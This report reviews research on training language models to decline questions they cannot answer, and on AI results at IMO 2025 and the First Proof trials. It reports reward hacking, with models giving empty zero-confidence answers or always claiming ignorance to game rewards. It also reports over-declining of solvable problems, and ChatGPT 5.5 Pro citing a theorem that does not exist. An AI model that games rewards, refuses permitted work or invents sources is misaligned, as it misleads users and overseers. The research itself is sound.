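Wei and colleagues' main method gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. For each question, training compares several responses from the model and reinforces those that score above their average. If the model declines once and answers wrongly once, the average is −0.5, so training reinforces declining. Under the reward that treats declines and errors alike, both responses score the same, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

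Training favours declining whenever wrong answers in a group outnumber right ones, because a decline then scores above the group's average. For example, a group with one right answer, one decline and two wrong answers averages −0.25, while the decline scores 0. Wei and colleagues describe a group with at least one right answer as discouraging declining, but this one encourages it. The reward therefore trains the model to answer only when it is more than about 50% confident, as expected when a wrong answer loses one point.

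They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are Llama's results on CRAG without any documents to consult:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Declines and errors treated alike | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% | 42.8% |
| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70.4% |

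The published results do not include forced answers from the model trained with the three-way reward. The model in the middle row started from the same point, was trained on the same questions, and answers everything, so its 42.8% accuracy is a reasonable estimate of the missing figure. On that assumption, the three-way model submitted about 90% of its right answers and 28% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. The same estimate gives 0.58 for the original model.

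After training, the model clearly declined more selectively, but the original model may already have had much of the information needed to do so. When Wei and colleagues sampled the original model repeatedly and took the most common response, it made fewer errors and declined more often, without any training. Its responses to a question must therefore have contained clues to its mistakes that it did not use when answering once. Without a comparison at matched coverage, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better monitoring and how much from acting on existing doubts.

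The selectivity carried over to other factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama got 44% right both before and after training, while its wrong answers fell from 49% to 31%. But on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Qwen2.5-7B declined 91% of the questions after training, and its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, this time letting Llama consult web pages. The thresholds below follow from the rewards.

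| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. About 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, which fits a threshold that moved from 50% to 75%. The change from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, since only 13% of the newly withheld answers would have been right and the rule predicts between 25% and 50%. These are separate training runs, so small differences in capability may also contribute. Still, a developer can more than double how often a model declines by changing only this reward.

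Damani and colleagues ran the missing forced-answer test on another model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with one point for a right answer, half a point for declining and nothing for an error, which is the same reward on a different scale. When then told never to decline, the model got 62.1% right on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, compared with 63.0% for a copy given ordinary training. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the copy. Training with a reward for declining therefore reduced capability by almost nothing and improved monitoring somewhat. The comparison does not include the model's coverage when it was free to decline, so it is unclear how well the model used that monitoring.

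*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards a model as highly for declining as for answering correctly. A model could get the full reward by declining every question, but the paper argues that the smallest change from its original behaviour is to keep the right answers it is confident in and decline where it is doubtful. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, but its share of right answers fell by less than 15% relative to its earlier level. Declining the same number of questions at random would have reduced that share by about 55%.

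Models sometimes end up declining everything. *KARL* (2026) traces this to early training, when many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and declines. A fixed three-way reward then favours declining so strongly that the model may stop attempting questions before it finds right answers, which the paper calls an "abstention trap". A poor grader can have a similar effect, because if it rejects right answers for their wording, declining becomes the best way to earn reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got essentially none right.

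### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' main method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), requires the model to answer every question and state its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 points and a wrong one loses 0.64. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best policy is to state exactly p, which earns p² points on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

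The first term is essential. When the researchers rewarded only the accuracy of the model's confidence, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect even though none of its answers were correct.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer. They tested the model on complete questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

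| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.68 |

The model always answers, so coverage is 100% and these are all forced-answer results. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy stayed about the same and monitoring improved, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. More caution alone could not have raised the AUROC.

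But some of the gain came from teaching the model to state information it already had. The researchers also measured the ordinarily trained model's confidence by the average probability of the words in its answer. On HotpotQA, this measure had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for the calibration-trained model's stated confidence. On TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory, the word probabilities were no better than chance (0.50), while the calibration-trained model's stated confidence was informative (0.73). The evidence that training produced new monitoring is therefore much stronger on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA.

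Transfer was uneven. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the AUROC was only 0.55, with a margin of error of 0.05. The average calibration error on the six unfamiliar sets was 21 percentage points, too large for a user to rely on a confidence threshold.

Training on mathematics gave a similar result on mathematics questions. Accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% after ordinary training, and AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.47. A version that was first trained on written examples of doubt reached an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. It often worked out the right answer and then entered an unrelated number. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the apparent loss of capability came from this habit, which it had learned during mathematics training.

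### Asking a model whether it knows

Park and colleagues asked each question twice, in separate conversations. The direct question asked for a short answer. The meta question asked the model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point if its direct answer was right and another if its "Yes" or "No" matched whether that answer was right. A right answer with "Yes" therefore earned two points, a wrong answer with "Yes" earned none, and the other two combinations earned one each.

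As with calibration, the point for accuracy prevents cheating. When the researchers rewarded only the match, the model began to reply "I don't know" to every direct question, so "No" was always the right reply.

Standard training methods adjust a model one response at a time, but this reward depends on two responses, so the researchers used an evolution strategy. They made 32 copies of the model with small random changes, scored each copy on 256 trivia questions and moved the model towards the better copies. They repeated this 750 times.

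They measured monitoring with the d′ formula for answering and declining, with "Yes" in place of answering. They also reported how often the direct answer was wrong when the model claimed to know it. The table gives results before and after training.

| Model | Direct accuracy | d′ | Claimed to know | Wrong when claiming to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% → 41.9% | 0.20 → 0.93 | 54% → 38% | 54% → 36% |
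| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% → 51.2% | 0.29 → 1.02 | 18% → 51% | 54% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% → 60.7% | 0.64 → 0.94 | 36% → 68% | 33% → 27% |
| Gemma3 4B | 46.5% → 55.6% | 0.04 → 0.92 | 19% → 53% | 52% → 28% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 53.7% → 55.6% | 0.20 → 0.89 | 15% → 58% | 39% → 30% |

Four of the five models claimed to know more answers after training, so greater caution cannot explain their improvement. The smallest model did become more cautious, but its d′ also rose sharply while its accuracy barely changed. Some of the other models became much more accurate, which makes their results harder to interpret. The cleanest evidence comes from a comparison in which Park and colleagues trained two of the models with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Wei and colleagues used. The 1.5B model's d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.70 while its accuracy stayed at about 43%, and the 3B model's d′ rose from 0.29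 to 0.87 while its accuracy stayed at about 35%.

The models' graded confidence, which the researchers calculated from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No", suggests a smaller improvement than the models' actual replies do. For the 1.5B model, the evolution strategy raised the AUROC of this confidence from 0.67 to 0.75. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width, d′ rose from about 0.63 to 0.96, less than half the rise in the table. Much of the training's effect was therefore to make the model's replies reflect information it already had.

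Claiming not to know an answer is also different from declining to give one. Park and colleagues tested declining with a prompt, not used in training, that let the model reply "I don't know" instead of answering. Their alignment score for this test appears to count every decline as a success, so the numbers of wrong answers and declines can be estimated from it. After training, the 1.5B model's declines rose from about 14% to 29%, and its wrong answers fell from 48% to 35%. With its direct answers as the forced test, its choices to answer or decline had an AUROC of about 0.53 before training and 0.62 after. The 7B model declined about 10% of questions both before and after training, although its "Yes" and "No" replies had become more informative.

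### Avoiding a whole subject

A model that answers film questions well and history questions badly can earn rewards by declining every history question. This raises its AUROC, as does declining any question that sounds obscure, even if the model cannot detect any of its own errors.

R-Tuning, an older method, can teach a model to decline problems it can solve. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model attempts each training question 256 times. If every attempt fails, the researchers train it to answer that question with "I don't know". After this training on factual questions, the model declined 91% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83% to 2%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined only 3% of the same problems and got 85% right.

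Park and colleagues also tried R-Tuning. The model's average precision, the method's own measure, rose from 15% to 93%, but its d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24 and its accuracy halved to 21.2%. Its "Yes" and "No" replies matched whether its answers were right 78.5% of the time. Always replying "No" would have matched 78.8% of the time, because that share of its answers was wrong. The published figures imply that it replied "No" to more than 99% of questions.

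A test of only unanswerable questions cannot detect this kind of avoidance. Shi and colleagues report that their training on unanswerable mathematics transferred to SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them. But all five answerable test sets consisted of mathematics or science problems, so a model that declined every ordinary factual question would have scored just as well.

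Park and colleagues tested their trained models on three other sets of factual questions, partly to rule out reliance on familiar topics. The 1.5B model's d′ rose on all three, for example from 0.19 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. This is good evidence that the training did not depend on one set of questions. The model could still be avoiding certain topics, however, because a rule such as "I know films but not history" could work on any general trivia set.

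Park and colleagues' stronger test used invented facts, much like the experiment suggested above to rule out familiar-sounding questions. They taught the 1.5B model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its accuracy on the fictional questions stayed at about 51%, while its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model had learned to consult its own knowledge.

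Their other figures undermine that conclusion. After training, the model got 48.91% of the fictional questions wrong, so replying "No" to every question would have matched its results 48.91% of the time. Its actual replies matched 48.97% of the time. Given a d′ of 0.65, this means it replied "Yes" to fewer than one question in a thousand. The d′ therefore depends on a tiny number of "Yes" replies, and the model replied "No" to almost all the questions it had just learned to answer.

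The opposite happened in Chinese. The same training raised the 1.5B model's d′ from 0.08 to 0.29, a small improvement in monitoring, but the published figures imply that the model claimed to know about 97% of the answers while getting only 6% right. Its claims to know an answer were still almost worthless to a user.

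## The unanswered problem at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known example of an AI model declining to answer involves the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, who get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each solution earns up to seven points. In July 2025, OpenAI tested an experimental reasoning model on the problems under the same time limits, without tools or internet access. The model solved the first five and produced no solution to the sixth. Three former medallists marked each proof and agreed on a score of 35 out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal.

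The scoring rules gave the model no reason to leave a problem blank. As on most benchmarks, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, and at the olympiad it occasionally earns points. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, graders give partial credit sparingly, and a right answer without a proof gets at most one point.

### The team's account

Alexander Wei, who led the work, at first announced only that the model "did not produce a solution" to problem 6. The mathematician Daniel Litt then asked whether the gold-medal models had submitted wrong answers to it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes Wei's reply that the model "knew" (his quotation marks) it had no correct solution. Wei added that he was not going into much detail about the setup, and that this ability had been one of the early signs that excited the team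 about its research. If so, the team had already seen it on other problems, and those results would be better evidence than a single unanswered problem.

Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown gave a fuller account in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Hsu said that the team had spent a lot of computing power on problem 6. She said it was a little disappointing to get "No answer" after so much work, but good that the model had not made something up. (The Decoder attributes this remark to Brown.) The interviewer called it "an amazing level of self-awareness". Brown said more cautiously that the model admits it doesn't know "at least more frequently" than earlier ones.

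The amount of computing matters because a model can also decline without trying. Scientific American reported in 2026 that a basic language model may avoid an unsolved problem by saying it is too hard, and that developers use other models to make it keep trying. Hsu's account makes it unlikely that the olympiad model gave up early.

Brown could not follow the proofs, but he could tell how confident the model seemed from its working, which contained the word "good" when things were going well and many question marks when they were not. Hsu recalled the phrase "Seems hard" and, when asked whether it had appeared on problem 6, said the team "got that a lot". The phrase would not indicate failure if it appeared just as often in the working on the five solved problems. Kirichenko and colleagues found that other reasoning models also expressed doubt about questions they could answer, so the team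 would need to compare the working on all six problems.

Brown also said that about a year earlier, before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, a Stanford mathematics professor had proposed working together on hard problems. With each new reasoning model, the professor asked whether it could solve the same problem. Brown sent back the model's output, and the professor replied that it was wrong. When the professor asked again after the olympiad, the new model still could not solve the problem, but Brown said that "at least this time it recognizes that it can't solve it".

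This story has an advantage over many comparisons of models, because the question stayed the same and someone outside OpenAI judged the answers. But the earlier models may have been just as unsure and answered anyway. Brown also does not mention a similar problem that the new model could solve, so the model might have declined any research problem the professor sent. The models also differed in more than self-assessment, since Brown says elsewhere that o1 thought for seconds and the new model for hours.

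The Decoder calls the professor's problem unsolved, but Brown spoke only of hard problems. If the problem is a known open one, a model could decline to answer just by recognising it.

### Five moderate problems and one brutal one

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the exam's unusual mix of problems made it a poor test of new abilities. The group used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

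| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No answer |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen's ratings go back to 2000, and only one other year had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Only two other problems in that time were rated 50, or "brutal".

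With a gap this wide, even a crude sense of difficulty would have picked out the right problem to decline. If the model would have failed problem 6 when forced to answer, its choices had a perfect Type-2 AUROC of 1.00. Declining anything rated above 30 would have scored the same, and so would declining problem 6 without reading it. The second rule has some basis, because the hardest problem is usually the third or the sixth. A model that declined one problem at random would have had a one in six chance of choosing correctly.

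The 2025 olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, which also makes it impossible to tell how cautious the model was. A more cautious model and a less cautious one could both have submitted the same five proofs and withheld the sixth. Problems nearer the limit of what AI could solve would have been more informative. Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad, and in May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved one rated 30 from a US contest.

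Problem 6 does not sound especially hard. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and column stays uncovered. Epoch AI notes that the problem is easy to understand and that the obvious guess, 4,048, is far too high. The answer is 2,112. Like the question about the capital of Australia, the problem tempts people into a confident mistake. A model that judged difficulty only from the wording might well have submitted an argument for 4,048. OpenAI's model did not, so its decision not to answer probably depended on something that happened during the attempt. A check could have exposed a flaw, but the model could also have gone hours without progress, which someone timing the attempt would have noticed too.

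We also do not know what the model would have written if forced to answer. Epoch AI states that no language model found the right number, but it infers this partly from the fact that no AI system got partial credit. A blank answer gets no credit, whatever the model has worked out, so this inference does not apply to OpenAI's model.

*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that public models scored below 40% on the same exam. Better problem-solving can explain the five proofs but not the blank, because a stronger model could still have bluffed on the sixth problem. Unlike the 40 blanks in the 100-question example, this one could hide at most one extra solution.

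### Right at the first submission

Epoch AI considered reliability the real achievement. OpenAI's and Google's models each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs with no logical gaps.

The five correct solutions may be better evidence of monitoring than the blank is. If each attempt at these problems had a 70% chance of being right, a system that submitted one attempt at random for each problem would get all five right only 17% of the time. At 90%, it would do so 59% of the time. So either the system almost never failed on these problems, or it was good at choosing among its attempts. A sense of which problems are hard would not have helped it choose among attempts at the same problem. OpenAI could show which explanation is true by publishing the share of attempts at each problem that were correct.

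Epoch AI also considers it plausible that the model recognised its failure on problem 6, because language models are decent judges of competition proofs. MathArena used this ability when it tested public models. Each model made 32 attempts at a problem and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, which reportedly improved the results a good deal. But a separate checking step could use the same ability to reject a failed proof, so the argument doesn't favour self-knowledge in the model that wrote it.

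### An undisclosed way of combining attempts

Brown said that the olympiad system ran computations in parallel and had "a multi-agent component", but that the team would probably not give much detail. Google DeepMind (2025) says its system also explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before giving a final answer. Any such system needs a way to turn many attempts into one submission, and that step can leave a problem unanswered.

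Whether a system can end with no answer depends on its design. A knockout tournament always produces a winner, but a pass-or-fail check can reject every candidate. Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* describes a system that solved five of the same six problems using a public Google model. At the final stage, it checks a proof five times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Suppose each check wrongly passes a faulty proof 20% of the time and correctly passes a sound one 95% of the time. If the checks were independent, about 3 in 10,000 faulty proofs would get through, along with 77% of sound ones. Repeated checks by one model tend to miss the same errors, so a real filter would let more faulty proofs through. Still, a system like this can return nothing even when the model that wrote the proof was confident in it.

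The AI company Harmonic's system solved the five easier problems with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so a system that submits only what Lean accepts will leave a blank whenever it fails, even if it cannot judge its own work. Harmonic's result looks much like OpenAI's, with five proofs and nothing for problem 6.

However, Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, listed "no evaluation harness" among the reasons for excitement about the result. This may mean that no separate software checked the proofs. It could also mean only that OpenAI had built nothing special for the olympiad, in which case one of the agents could still have checked the others' work. If the "no answer" came from such a check, the model might present a flawed proof as correct when someone uses it without the multi-agent system.

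### Tao's team leader

Terence Tao, a mathematician and former olympiad gold medallist, responded to the year's AI results with a three-part post, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes in full. He compared an AI company to the leader of a national team of six students. The leader could give the students more time, rewrite the questions, let them work together or steer them away from dead ends. The leader could also submit only the best of the six students' solutions or, if none was satisfactory, submit nothing and silently withdraw. The students would still have written everything submitted, but Tao argued that a team that might not reliably earn bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these changes.

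If each of the six students has a 40% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others, there is a 95% chance that at least one will solve it. A leader who can recognise a correct proof can therefore raise the success rate from 40% to 95% by choosing which answer to submit. When all six fail, the leader leaves a blank, even if none of the students realises that they have failed.

OpenAI's blank could have come from software that filtered out a bad proof, which would make it a product of the harness, or from a person who withheld one, which would be selective reporting. Wei said that he watched the model's partial progress and checked its work by hand before sending it to the graders, so he could have withheld an answer. Nothing in the team's account suggests that anyone did, and Hsu describes "No answer" as the model's own output. OpenAI also disclosed that the sixth solution was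 missing. But it had not published its method in advance or entered the contest officially, so it could have kept a poor overall result to itself.

Tao wrote that his remarks were not about any single result, and that he would not comment on self-reported scores whose methods had not been disclosed beforehand. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing the companies used, whether people were involved and whether the results could be reproduced. Dolinar did confirm Google's score of 35, but this did not verify the method behind it.

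*IMO 2025* (2025), a personal account of the event, objects to claims that AI solutions were "officially graded", because consulting a few individual graders is different from going through the contest's official channels. It calls for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the test conditions.

Mowshowitz replies to Tao that running many attempts at once is fair, because AI systems can do the same in real use. He adds that the objections matter mainly for comparing models of similar ability. This is a reasonable reply if the question is whether AI can solve olympiad problems, but judging whether the model recognised its own failure requires the details that Tao wanted disclosed.

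### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, AI systems solved all six problems on the 2026 exam. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) scored 42 out of 42. Huawei announced the same score. Only seven of the 666 students matched it, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers graded the solutions.

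Those conditions address some of the objections to the 2025 results, but they don't rule out multiple attempts or automatic checks. According to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), Huawei entered a system that was built for contests, checks intermediate results and uses outside tools.

A model with a perfect score has no failures to recognise, so these results are no evidence about monitoring. Weaker models are more useful. For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, which makes a coding tool, gave eight models the 2026 problems and told each to submit its strongest complete solution. This is close to a forced-answer test. DeepSeek V4 Flash got full marks on three problems and between two and four points on each of the others. A tester could now give it the option to decline and see whether it declines the three it did not fully solve. The scores alone cannot show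 whether a model would decline, because a blank answer can score the same as a failed attempt. GLM 5.2, for example, scored zero on three problems and would also have scored zero by leaving them blank.

Cline made several attempts with every model and kept the best score on each problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash's total of 30 was one point above the gold-medal cutoff, so it might well have missed gold with a single attempt. If a model solves a problem half the time, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed 94% of the time. Cline disclosed how it chose the scores, but someone who saw only the scores could easily assume they came from a single attempt.

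Scores also depend on the test setup and graders. Kimi K3 scored 35 in Cline's test but 42 in one by the investor Deedy Das, a difference of seven points, which is the full value of one problem.

### Running problem 6 again

Perfect scores in 2026 do not mean that the same models could have solved problem 6 from 2025. *IMO 2025* calls comparisons of AI models from one year to the next essentially impossible because the exam's content changes so much. Giving newer models the old problem would avoid that difficulty, but its solutions have been public since 2025, and a newer model may have learned them in training. MathArena uses newly released competitions to avoid this kind of contamination.

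A correct proof from a newer model could therefore reflect either ability or memory. A confident wrong proof would be more informative, because it would show that the model could still fail to recognise its own mistakes on this problem. If the model declined, there would again be several possible explanations. Published totals are even less informative. LLM Stats' *IMO 2025* lists a self-reported score of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 exam for MiniMax M3, a 2026 model. From this total, we cannot tell whether the model lost its seven points on problem 6, or whether it submitted a wrong proof there or none.

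None of these tests would explain why the 2025 model returned "no answer". To find out, OpenAI would have to rerun the original model, which it trained before the problem became public. It could run the model many times without the multi-agent system. If single attempts also ended in "no answer", the model itself was declining. If they ended in confident but faulty proofs, the "no answer" came from the multi-agent system. OpenAI could also give problem 6 to older models such as o1 and tell them explicitly that they may decline. If they declined it but still answered the problems they could solve, the new model may have differed from them mainly in caution.

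## The First Proof trials on research mathematics

The 2025 olympiad left one unanswered problem to explain, and its solution has since become public. First Proof, a series of trials organised by research mathematicians, has used thirty problems with unpublished solutions, in three rounds of ten. In every round, at least one AI system left a problem unanswered. The organisers tightened the rules each time, which removed some possible reasons for not answering.

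In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed the first ten problems, which had come up in their own research, on 5 February 2026. Each problem had a proof of at most five pages, which they kept secret until the end of 13 February.

### February 2026: entrants run their own systems

Anyone could take part in the first round, and the organisers did not grade the results. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions almost impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work an AI system had done without help.

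OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. That left five proofs it thought were very likely right, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

These ten attempts are not a forced-answer test of one model. OpenAI was still training the model that week, and it solved problems 9 and 10 before problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and they asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

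James R. Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the training was meant to make the model more rigorous, so that it could think for many hours and remain highly confident in its conclusions. But the confidence ratings in OpenAI's post come from people, so they do not show whether the model could tell its five likely successes from the rest.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia left some problems unanswered. Feng and colleagues ran two versions, Aletheia A and Aletheia B, each on a different base model. Both offered proofs for the same six problems.

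| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | Better of the two | OpenAI's view of its own attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Undecided |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Nothing | Removed by a check | Nothing | Undecided |
| 4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Likely right |
| 5 | Right | Misread the question | Right | Likely right |
| 6 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Likely right |
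| 7 | Seriously flawed | Right | Right | Undecided |
| 8 | Inadequate | Right, say 5 of 7 experts | Right, say 5 of 7 experts | Undecided |
| 9 | Right | Right | Right | Likely right |
| 10 | Right | Right | Right | Likely right |
| Right out of submitted | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | At least 5 of 10 |

Aletheia's headline result of six out of six takes the better proof from its two versions on each problem. Version A alone produced two bad proofs among six, and version B alone produced one. To end up with six good proofs, someone has to know which proof to keep when the two versions differ in quality.

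It also depends on problem 8. The experts largely agreed about the mathematics of version B's proof, and none found an error. They disagreed about whether such a sketchy argument was publishable after minor revisions, the standard that Feng and colleagues had adopted.

### Declining, running out of time and filtering

Feng and colleagues describe Aletheia's blanks as "self-filtering", which they call one of the system's key design principles. But the term covers both timeouts and explicit "No solution found" messages, and the published table does not separate the two. A system that times out has not judged its work to be wrong, and might have finished a correct proof with more time.

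Even the explicit message may not come from the model that wrote the proofs, because one component of Aletheia generates proofs and another, the verifier, checks whether to accept them.

After Aletheia had finished, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, did a further check. It was instructed to act as a peer reviewer and mark each proof correct, fixable or wrong. Of the 13 proofs it reviewed, it rejected version B's proof for problem 3, rewrote two of version A's and passed the other ten unchanged.

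Experts later judged nine of the twelve surviving proofs to be right. If the rejected proof was wrong, the check removed one of four bad proofs and no good ones, so most of Aletheia's reliability must have come from earlier steps. One of the rewritten proofs, version A's for problem 7, was still seriously flawed.

Other automatic checkers may also struggle with this proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the proof's error as well hidden and hard for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to refute. To test whether their own checking system could find the error, the researchers removed a second argument that might distract it and added an assumption that specialists take for granted.

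People also found the proofs hard to judge. Before the deadline, the Google team and its experts rated nine proofs from the two versions, and they later reversed three of those ratings. They had passed version A's inadequate proof for problem 8 after a quick reading, marked version A's correct proof for problem 10 as wrong because of a miscommunication, and guessed that version B's correct proof for problem 7 was wrong. If the team had withheld every proof it doubted, it would have lost the only correct solution to problem 7.

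The team also started a third version, which used more computing power on each problem, but stopped it to save money soon after it solved problems 2 and 9. The pre-deadline table lists "N/A" for this version on the other eight problems. A note explains "N/A" as either "No solution found" or a timeout, but at least some of these entries are probably there because the team stopped the run.

### Were Aletheia's blanks well chosen?

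OpenAI's likely successes include problems 4 and 6, which both versions of Aletheia left blank. An AI system with some human help could therefore probably solve them that week. Whether Aletheia was right to leave them blank depends on what it would have submitted if forced to answer, which nobody tested.

The Type-2 AUROC of each version's choices depends heavily on whether it could have solved the problems left blank. If both versions would have failed on all four, the AUROC is 0.83 for version A and 0.90 for version B. If both could have solved problems 4 and 6, it falls to 0.58 for A and 0.69 for B.

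Aletheia does not seem to have declined the problems that sounded hardest. A book by one of the First Proof organisers had listed problem 7 as open, and Aletheia used about ten times more computing power on it than the team had seen before. Both versions still submitted a proof, and version B's was correct.

The comparison with OpenAI weakly supports the same conclusion. Aletheia answered problem 7, where OpenAI was unsure of its own attempt, and left blank problems 4 and 6, which OpenAI probably solved. One would expect this pattern if Aletheia's blanks depended on its own failures rather than on how hard the problems are for AI systems in general. Confirming this would require showing that Aletheia could not solve problems 4 and 6.

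### June 2026: the organisers run the tests

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four systems themselves for the second round (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system could use only models the public could access. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without further human contact. The organisers published the code, the logs and every proof.

About thirty specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Two or three read each proof, and the editors combined their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two count as passes here. Nature described the trial as the first to combine research-level problems that were absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

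These rules removed much of what had made February's results hard to interpret. Entrants could no longer coach their systems, choose among several runs, grade their own proofs or withhold bad results. A harness could still make many attempts and choose among them, but only without human help.

The problems suited the question better than the olympiad's had. Before the trial, the problem authors gave candidate problems to several strong models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten. This screening removed the very easy problems that can make any system look good at monitoring.

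The organisers do not give totals by system, so the table below counts their verdicts on individual proofs. It lists separately the failed proofs that, according to the editors' summaries, were presented as incomplete.

| System | Main model | Passed | Failed, admitted incomplete | Failed, other | No output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $3,186 |
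| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | $1,014 |

The rules called for ten solutions and a blank earned no credit, so this round was close to a forced-answer test and measures capability fairly well. But submitting a proof while admitting that it is incomplete is also a kind of declining, and it earned no more credit than a bluff. If those five proofs counted as declined, ProofCouncil's accuracy when answering would be 75%, compared with 56% for UCLA Moonshot, 50% for ChatGPT and 14% for Momus.

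Problem 4, which no system solved, shows how much the distinction matters to a reader. The submissions from ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro were both rejected. ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and it attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem.

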